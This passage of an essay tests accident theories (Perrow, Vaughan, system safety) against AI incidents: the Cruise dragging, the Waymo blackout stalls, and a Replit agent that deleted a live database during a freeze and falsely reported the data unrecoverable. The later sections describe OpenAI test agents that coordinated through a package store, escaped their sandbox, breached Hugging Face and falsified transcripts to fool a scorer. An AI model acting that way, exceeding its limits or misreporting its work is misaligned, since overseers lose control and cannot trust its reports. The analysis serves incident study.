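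Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow that complexity makes accidents more likely and that redundancy can backfire. They dispute his claim that engineers can offer only redundancy and other additions. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts from one another, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect them wrongly. These measures often make a system simpler. Perrow also recommended simpler designs, so the two sides are closer on this point than their arguments suggest.

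Their more damaging objection is that his grid does not predict which industries have accidents. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, the combination he considered dangerous, but no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated as less complex and less tightly coupled, has always been dangerous. The comparison also confuses how likely an accident is with how much harm it would do. A bakery and an oil refinery both transform materials, but a bakery is safer mainly because it contains less that can explode or poison people, however complicated its machinery.

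In a note that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow admitted that he might have inferred how complex or tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, his grid is partly based on the accident record it is supposed to explain. Leveson and colleagues would classify individual designs instead of whole industries, because two reactors can differ greatly in how tightly their parts are connected.

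Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite the high accident rate of chemical plants against Perrow, arguing that he considered manufacturing safe, but he classed chemical plants as dangerous, alongside nuclear power. He could also answer that his theory concerns one type of accident, so total accident rates do not test it. For example, mines could have many simple accidents but few normal ones.

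A further reply is that controls work only against hazards someone has identified. The price limit depends on the owner realising that prices could get out of control. Leveson and colleagues admit that nobody can fully analyse or test the most complex designs before using them, and that engineers often choose complexity because simpler designs would be less efficient. Their theory is also hard to disprove, because after any accident an investigator can name a control that would have stopped it. A fairer test would be to have engineers list a system's hazards before anyone uses it, then check how many later accidents came from those hazards.

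#### System safety applied to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* mainly criticises AI developers for treating good scores as evidence of safety, although a score describes one component under test conditions. The AUC in the title is the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model separates one group from another, such as harmful text from harmless text.

One of its examples is a model that American health providers used to choose patients for extra care. The model used the cost of past treatment to measure how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem. The paper gives similar reasons for doubting that developers can make a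 system safe just by adding a filter or a second model to check the first one's output.

The paper lists six lessons that AI developers have not learned from earlier disasters. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, work in a constant rush and discourage bad news. They also assume that safe components make a safe system, and blame operators for problems the operators could not control. Only the point about components depends on the kind of interaction Perrow studied. The others are mostly management failures, and the paper argues that in famous disasters people usually knew about the hazards but did not act on them.

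The paper uses Chernobyl to illustrate three of these six lessons, on haste, interactions between working components, and unfair blame of operators, so the disaster is weak evidence for any one of them. The paper also argues that safety work can reduce risk but never "solve" it, which is consistent with Perrow's view that some accidents can't be prevented.

### How danger comes to look normal

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed and let hot gas burn through a booster rocket. The night before the launch, a contractor's engineers had objected to launching in cold weather. A presidential commission found that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had broken internal rules and kept the dispute from their superiors.

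The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch because she needed an example of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she picked the three most controversial rule violations to study closely. More than a year into the work, she found that the managers had complied fully with NASA's rules. She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

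NASA had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Engineers diagnosed and fixed the problem each time, for example by adding heat-resistant putty, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. Reviewers compared new damage with the damage they had last accepted instead of with the original standard. If each review accepts 10 per cent more damage than the one before, the limit more than doubles after eight reviews, although nobody decides to double it. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People inside NASA believed they were following procedure, and the deviance was visible mainly to outsiders after the accident.

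A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each launch had a one in 20 chance of disaster, ten in a row would still succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* applies Vaughan's idea to the companies building the most advanced AI. It identifies four mechanisms that make danger seem normal, and finds signs of each in those companies:

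- **Production pressure:** competition makes people who want to delay a release prove that it is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
- **False assurance:** a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, so the company trusts both the model and the tests more than it should.
- **Structural secrecy:** safety researchers, product teams and leaders work separately, so a warning may never reach anyone with the power to act on it.
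- **Weak oversight:** companies write, apply and enforce many of their own safety rules, and outsiders lack the expertise to check them.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, show how weak oversight can cause deaths. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, later gave it more control over the aircraft, and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled engineers who raised concerns.

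The paper also presents a reading of Three Mile Island as complementary to Perrow's. On this account, operators had dealt with small anomalies for years through informal workarounds, which gradually became standard practice. The crew's habit of ignoring the hot drain pipe supports this reading.

The paper recommends interrupting this process with safety teams that do not report to the managers responsible for releasing products, anonymous incident reporting, and outside evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access. Each new model would need its own evidence of safety, even if the previous one had behaved well. Appointing an official critic would probably not be enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when their colleagues saw the disagreement as an exercise.

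The evidence that AI companies are drifting towards disaster is still indirect. The paper admits that departures by safety researchers and changes to safety policies could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. It proposes comparing successive versions of those policies to see whether changes follow new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or whether rules loosen after moves by competitors, which would suggest that danger is becoming normal to the companies. This test is practical, but it may be inconclusive if a company changes its rules soon after both a safety finding and a rival's launch.

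Perrow's defenders can reply, as he did, that investigators ignore places with the same conditions but no accident. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* studies three disasters and no organisation that accepted similar anomalies safely. It acknowledges that its cases show how the normalization of deviance works, not how often it ends in failure. Perrow's theory may also explain why it starts. A complex system produces so many small anomalies that staff cannot treat each one as a crisis, so they have to accept some without knowing which are dangerous. But this defence does not work for cases like *Challenger*, where engineers had identified the dangerous part and argued against the launch.

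### What each theory predicts

One accident can support several of these explanations. For example, a rushed contractor may build a needlessly complex system for a poorly trained crew. The most useful evidence for telling the explanations apart is usually a record made before the accident that shows who knew about the danger and what they did about it.

| Theory | Causes an investigator should find | Warning signs beforehand | Remedy that should work |
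|---|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | Several failures that interacted in an unforeseen way, with too little slack to stop them | Small anomalies that nobody could have connected with the accident | A simpler system with more slack, or none at all |
| High reliability | Operators without the training, attention or authority to contain a mistake | Near misses that staff did not report or managers did not study | A strong safety culture, constant practice, and authority to stop work |
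| Software development | A design fault that early testing with users could have exposed | Complaints from users, or a known fault without a timely fix | Short development cycles with users involved from the start |
| System safety | Missing or inadequate control over how parts interact, even if every part worked | A hazardous state that an analysis of the whole system could have identified | A design that removes the hazard, or limits that return the system to safety |
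| Normalisation of deviance | A series of approved decisions, each accepting slightly more risk | Repeated anomalies that reviewers recorded and accepted | Independent safety staff, and new evidence of safety before each release |

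## Did the AI incidents of 2018 to 2025 fit the theory?

Three civilian incidents left enough evidence to test these explanations. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database, and that December, Waymo's robotaxis stalled across San Francisco during a power cut. For each incident, an investigator can ask whether several failures interacted, who had foreseen the incident, whether people understood it in time, and whether there was enough slack to stop it. Judged by the same questions, the 2018 Uber crash resulted mostly from poor management, since the company knew about the danger.

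### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against a red signal when oncoming traffic stopped her partway. A Nissan hit her, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and drove away. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published two reports that it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

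| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman could collide, but it does not consider that possibility |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
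| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The car moved again because its software got the point of impact wrong. Just before the collision, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car. The software treated side collisions as less severe than frontal ones, so the car began to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The dragging ended because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

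Several failures clearly interacted. Exponent declined to name a single root cause for the whole incident because the car, the woman, the Nissan and the surroundings had affected one another in complicated ways. It also found no broken hardware or software. Apart from the map error, the crash resembles the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose parts all worked as specified.

There was also almost no slack, because the car stood still for a twentieth of a second and was already moving when the remote staff connected. The pullover was a safeguard meant to get a car out of traffic after a collision, so the incident is a clear example of Maas's claim that added safeguards create new failures.

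How foreseeable the accident was depends on how narrowly one describes it. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical", and few engineers would have predicted this exact sequence. But driving on after a collision without checking what the car has hit is obviously dangerous, and Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would not have done so. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote staff to confirm that the car could move would have avoided the dragging. That rule would have worked even if nobody had predicted the Nissan, the raised leg or the map error.

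The evidence on the first impact is less clear. Exponent's summary suggests that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Koopman, citing a calculation elsewhere in the report, writes that the car would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane.

Cruise took hours to understand what had happened in the accident. One remote operator had seen the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. Yet the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the accident. The 14-second video that staff were studying did not show the car pulling over. A full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. According to one employee, the company had abandoned its incident playbook because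 it required too much manual work. Executives were occupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the original collision. As with the engineers' warnings before Three Mile Island, the crucial information did not reach the people who needed it, although someone had it.

The nine seconds on the road come closer to a normal accident than anything else in these three cases, but they probably fail Perrow's later test, which requires that everyone tried very hard to be safe. Koopman thinks Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, apparently for business and publicity reasons, and a driver in the car could have prevented the dragging. Cruise's response was simply poor management. Quinn Emanuel blamed it on poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and a lack of coordination. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, since the company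 wanted to win back its regulators' trust.

### The Replit agent

The evidence on the Replit case is thinner, because most of it comes from social media posts by the customer, Jason Lemkin, and by Replit's chief executive. Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent that writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any changes to live systems. The agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

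The agent then wrongly reported that Lemkin could not restore the data by returning to an earlier version. A post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, shows that he tried anyway and succeeded. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry, the agent had also reportedly produced fake data and invented test results.

Press coverage repeated the agent's explanation that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such explanations afterwards, in response to a question, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

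Replit's repairs are more informative, because they suggest that the freeze had been an instruction to the agent with no technical lock behind it. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development, where programmers try things out, had deleted data from the production database, which real users depend on, and that this "should never be possible". Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

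This was a component failure accident. The agent issued a command that deleted the data, and nothing blocked it. Programmers commonly keep test data and live data apart to prevent this kind of mistake, so the missing barrier was also poor design. Stored earlier versions provided the slack by making the deletion reversible.

The agent's false report about recovery was a second failure, and it resembles the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island. If Lemkin had believed the report and given up, the temporary loss would have become a lasting one. He told Fortune that in future he would challenge such a claim.

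### The Waymo stoppages

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road.

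A small increase in demand can cause such a backlog. Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 18. If a blackout raises the number to 25, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait seven and a half minutes, even though every car and staff member is working as planned.

Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble until about 5 p.m., when requests rose far above usual. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes some stops with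 other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble at dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects on emergency services. A stalled Waymo contributed to a 40-minute ambulance delay, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving vehicles, compared with six the Saturday before. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the suspension did not clear the cars already stuck in the streets.

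The blackout caused a common-mode failure. The safeguards were remote staff for cars that hesitated and the hotline for cars that blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo said at a city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed both, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transport authority. More cars would make this worse, since they would all send requests to the same staff during the same blackout.

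Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that robotaxis also blocked one another. Staff might have to move one car before they could free the next, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. This part of the incident best fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity.

Much of the problem was foreseeable, although Waymo called the circumstances a "novel challenge". It had introduced the confirmation requests when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. San Francisco's dispatchers had already called the hotline five times on 8 June 2025, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. In Fortune (2025), Koopman said the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the stoppage an "operational management failure". His verdict is better than Waymo's because the company could have compared its staffing with the demand from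 a citywide blackout before one happened.

### Should a car move or wait?

Cruise's car moved without waiting for remote staff and dragged a woman, while Waymo's cars blocked an ambulance as they waited for remote staff. Koopman suggests that Cruise made its cars quick to pull over partly because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic, so the two failures may be connected.

Waymo now marks areas that have lost power, so that its cars ask for fewer confirmations there. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests. The first change clears the streets faster but removes some slack, because a person is now less likely to catch the mistake if a car misjudges a dark junction.

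Perrow would expect one safeguard to cause trouble for another in this way. But engineers don't have to use the same rule in every situation. A car that has just hit something can wait for a person to check, while a car at a traffic light that has lost power can proceed as a human driver would. The system-safety approach supports this distinction because the first car may injure someone by moving, while the second may obstruct an ambulance by staying still.

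### What the wider record shows

These three incidents cannot show how common normal accidents are. People investigated them because they were serious, embarrassing or highly visible, and a long investigation tends to find more contributing causes than a short news story does. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to check whether several failures interacted in each of a large set of incidents.

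Williams and Yampolskiy's count of 92 incidents did not test Perrow's theory, because it sorted them only by whether they involved malice. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* recommends a more detailed scheme, the Goals-Methods-Failures taxonomy, which links a system's purpose and technical design to the observed failures. To test the theory with it, coders would still have to record how the failures affected one another and who had foreseen those interactions.

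Even careful coding could not fix inconsistencies in the underlying records. The Future Society's report summarises a discussion among 36 experts in London in December 2025, who found that organisations define an AI incident in incompatible ways. Some definitions require proven harm, while others include near misses and hazards. They also differ on whether to include deliberate misuse and gradual effects such as job losses. A database that counts every fraudulent deepfake will therefore show a smaller share of normal accidents than one limited to malfunctions, even if both draw on the same events.

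The experts also found that incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. The three cases fit this finding. Lemkin publicised the Replit deletion himself. On 3 October, after senior staff had learned that Cruise's car had dragged the woman, the company was still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her. The first public report of the dragging appears to have been a Forbes article on 6 October, based on a local politician's account. Waymo's stalled cars were visible to the public, but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company did not release the figures at first. Waymo released the total three weeks later.

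Incident records can contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, describes the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin had recovered the data. A researcher who relied on that entry would overstate the harm and miss the slack that limited it.

Confidentiality probably makes interactions between companies' products harder to document than failures inside one product. One company may develop a model, a second may adapt it and a third may connect it to other software. The Future Society notes that their contracts typically keep each from seeing the others' data, so after an accident nobody can trace where the problem began. Normal accidents may therefore look rarer in the record than they are, while investigators' attention to dramatic cases has the opposite effect. Nobody can tell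 from the existing entries which bias is larger.

### What companies must report

Several reporting duties were in force by late 2026, but most of them apply only after harm:

| Duty | What companies must report | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal order on automated driving (2021) | Certain crashes | No |
| California's rule on robotaxi stoppages (2024) | Stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help | Some, since a stop counts even if it harms nobody |
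| California's SB 53 (in effect from January 2026) | Critical safety incidents involving the most advanced AI models | Mostly no, but it covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models (from August 2025) | Serious incidents | No |

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and medical devices, until December 2027 at the earliest. The Future Society recommends compulsory reports of severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that a duty to report everything would overwhelm regulators with trivial cases.

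Incident reports can be incomplete even when the law requires them. Cruise had to report the crash to the federal road safety regulator within a day and again after ten days. Both reports left out the dragging, which Cruise first included in its 30-day report of 2 November. Quinn Emanuel found that a paralegal had prepared the first report with little oversight, but found no evidence that Cruise intended to deceive its regulators. Anyone who classified the accident from the first two reports would have known that the car hit a pedestrian whom another driver had thrown into its path, but would have missed the misread impact, the map error and the pullover.

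California's stoppage rule comes closest to collecting data on near misses, since a robotaxi that blocks an empty street for five minutes might have blocked an ambulance on another evening. But Waymo claims that the detailed data is confidential, so the city cannot see how long each stop lasted or where it happened. In February 2026, SFMTA asked the commission to reject such claims for stops on public roads so that emergency planners could look for patterns before the next disaster.

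## Were the AI agent breaches of 2026 normal accidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real case of "loss of control", which AI researchers had long worried about. The immediate damage was limited. The breach is unusually well documented because the agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked and OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August.

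### From a missing file to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a computing environment without direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents could download software packages from an internal store, which OpenAI provided partly so they would not have to contact public sites.

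Agents had begun misusing this store two months earlier, during training. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave one agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the store, failed, and happened to leave a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note in the store asking for a file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

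| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | At about this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store during an ExploitGym run | An alarm went off; staff traced it to the run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Staff found the administrator access, rebuilt the store and blocked that route |
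| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI noticed neither |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alarm went off, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | The two companies found that they were probably investigating the same attack |

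Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched. Agents running an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

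Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the total (198 of 898) but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the board. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. The agents also developed signals for telling one another to hold or stop.

The two investigations differ on why about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could keep it from rejecting their answers. Within hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check.

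The intruders spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's network. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, they stole credentials, read an internal database and reached source code, and the whole campaign involved about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face detected them with its own AI-based monitoring. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* reports that public models and datasets were untouched.

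### Did staff let the run continue?

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued in September that the breach was chiefly a human failure. Townhall, a conservative American outlet, summarized the argument in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026). It says the main charge is that OpenAI's engineers saw a model exploiting a weakness in the package store and chose not to intervene. Townhall adds that they let the experiment continue to see what the model could do.

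OpenAI's report supports part of this. On 27 June, on-call staff knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but still advised that the run could continue. The report gives no reason for that advice, so it does not confirm that the staff were curious about what would happen.

But that was an earlier run, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. When the store failed on 4 July, staff investigated, took it offline and blocked the route the agents had used. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a different, previously unknown weakness. OpenAI says it first noticed the July activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and only because agents were attacking its own systems. If this account is correct, nobody at OpenAI watched the attack and let it go on.

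OpenAI's record is still poor. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had understood what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The most serious evidence against management came out a month after the technical report. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times investigation of 29 September. The Times, which had seen the messages, reported that two employees emailed senior executives months before the breach to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be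 released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. If the Times account is right, this is the production pressure that Vaughan's followers describe, in which people who want to slow down have to prove that there is a danger.

OpenAI has since reversed that burden of proof for its most serious alarms. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the run after the alarm of 27 June, since they had already confirmed that the agents were doing something forbidden.

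Most public information about who knew what still comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the company handled the incident, because OpenAI had left that out of their assignment. They also say little about June. They write that the agreed period began on 26 June but that nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) instead gives 7 July as the start of the period.

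### A badly trained model or a badly built sandbox?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned" with the goals of their tasks. The technical report traces this to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In later reviews, OpenAI found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. Serious cases of agents sharing data without permission also rose sharply.

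The model behind most of the attack had also been trained while the first message board was open. A weakness in the training environment therefore helped shape the model, which then encountered a similar weakness in the tests.

Some experts dislike the language of misalignment and "rogue" agents. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy, in a system that had been told to do the task and given the access to do it (quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*). *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but argues that anyone who uses this to play down the breach has missed the point. The two views are closer than they sound, because a reward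 that favours the wrong behaviour is one of alignment researchers' main worries. OpenAI's findings on training fit both descriptions.

Security engineers instead blame poor isolation. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the breach a classic example. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another but let all of them reach one shared component that was connected to the network. Engineers have dealt with sandbox escapes for more than 30 years, and they design modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, on the assumption that somebody will eventually get out. OpenAI's environment was weaker than these, even though it held models trained to break into software.

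Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, use "normal" in its everyday sense, not Perrow's. They accept much of the engineers' case, writing that known methods would have prevented the breach and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. But they do not think decades-old security practice is enough, because controlling AI agents is a partly unsolved problem that will get harder as the agents improve. This seems the best available diagnosis, since it explains why the July breach was avoidable without implying that the next one will be.

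An experiment that OpenAI ran after the breach supports the same conclusion. The company built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in its products. These preliminary results, which come from the company itself, suggest that an ordinary precaution would have helped a great deal. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and how much those seven agents could do would depend on whether they could find each other.

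### How far was it a normal accident?

The essay *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* applies Perrow's term to the breach and compares it with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell graduate student released to measure the size of the internet. A bug made the worm spread so fast that it disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. A loose group of administrators, many of them strangers to one another, worked through the night to stop it. The first Computer Emergency Response Team was announced five weeks later, with four part-time workers. The essay argues that people should expect such incidents as technology gets more complicated, and even welcome them, because a lucky accident prepares institutions for deliberate attacks.

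The worm is a useful comparison for the response to the 2026 breaches. In 2026, too, the victim, Hugging Face, and the source of the attack, OpenAI, worked separately for days. They made the connection when OpenAI told Hugging Face about stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. But the worm is a weak example of a normal accident, since a bug in one program caused most of the harm. And Perrow advised redesigning or abandoning technologies that could do extreme harm, not welcoming their accidents.

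The four questions from Perrow and Sagan's work give a more exact answer.

**Several failures interacted.** Agents given impossible tasks had a reason to look for workarounds, and training had rewarded some of them for finding one. They came into contact through the shared store and got out through unknown flaws in it, while nobody was reading their reasoning as they worked. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. As at Three Mile Island, the breach would probably have been smaller or would not have happened if any one of these conditions had been absent.

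The store also fits Perrow's warning about safeguards. OpenAI had introduced it to reduce the agents' contact with the outside world, but it became their main way out.

**The interaction was unforeseen in May but not in July.** There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI expected agents in separate sandboxes to start writing to each other through a package store, and this part of the story looks most like a normal accident. But by the end of June, staff had seen the message board, the forbidden internet access and agents using the store to reach other parts of the network. On 5 July they also found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. They had not seen the particular flaw that agents used a few days later. The June run was roughly to the July breach what the Davis-Besse incident was to Three Mile Island, because the same kind of event had already happened with less harm and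 the lesson did not reach the people who needed it.

**Operators did not understand the incident in time.** The staff who traced the June alarm knew what the agents were doing but misjudged how serious it was. Their leaders had the authority to halt the programme but did not understand the agents' messages. Perrow's dilemma of control predicts this kind of split between knowledge and authority, although a better reporting line might have prevented it.

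The agents made things harder by trying to falsify their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors see. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators because of how it was wired, whereas here parts of the system produced the misleading signal on purpose. Their target was the automated scorer, though, and there was little evidence that they tried to fool people.

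**There was enough slack to intervene.** Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's systems came more than three days later. OpenAI says the monitoring it has now would have alerted its security team over a day before the break-in. Once inside, the agents moved faster, going from one machine to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its repairs an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the old one was slower.

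The first message board may have been a normal accident, or at least the start of one. The breach was not a normal accident by Perrow's later standard, because OpenAI had weeks of warnings and days to act, and had not tried very hard to be safe.

One detail from the response does support the idea that safeguards interfere with each other. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to switch to an open model on its own computers. The filters hindered the investigation, though they had not caused the break-in.

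### Parts that look for gaps

Perrow's theory is mostly about unintended failures that happen to coincide, such as a valve sticking while a tag covers a light. The agents at OpenAI did not fail at random. They searched for a way past an obstacle, and when staff closed one way they found another. The rebuilt store blocked three early attempts on 6 July, but agents were on the internet again about 35 hours later.

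Layered safeguards can give much less protection when agents share what they find. Suppose a sandbox has three barriers, and an agent has a one in ten chance of getting through each. An agent working alone gets past all three one time in 1,000, so OpenAI would have to run about 1,000 agents before it could expect an escape. If the agents share their discoveries, a hole in the first barrier stays open for every later agent. It then takes about ten agents to get through each barrier and about 30 to get through all three, even though no barrier is weaker than before.

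The real agents shared discoveries in much this way. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no single agent could have, often because some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk. The message board mattered both because it let the agents communicate and because it gave them a common memory.

Scharre had made a related point that enemies can look for a weapon's rare failures and cause them on purpose, but OpenAI had no enemy in its sandbox. The closest precedent in the earlier literature may be the extra guard in Sagan's paper on redundancy, who turns out to be working for the thieves. Unlike the guard, the agents were not working for an outsider and were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them.

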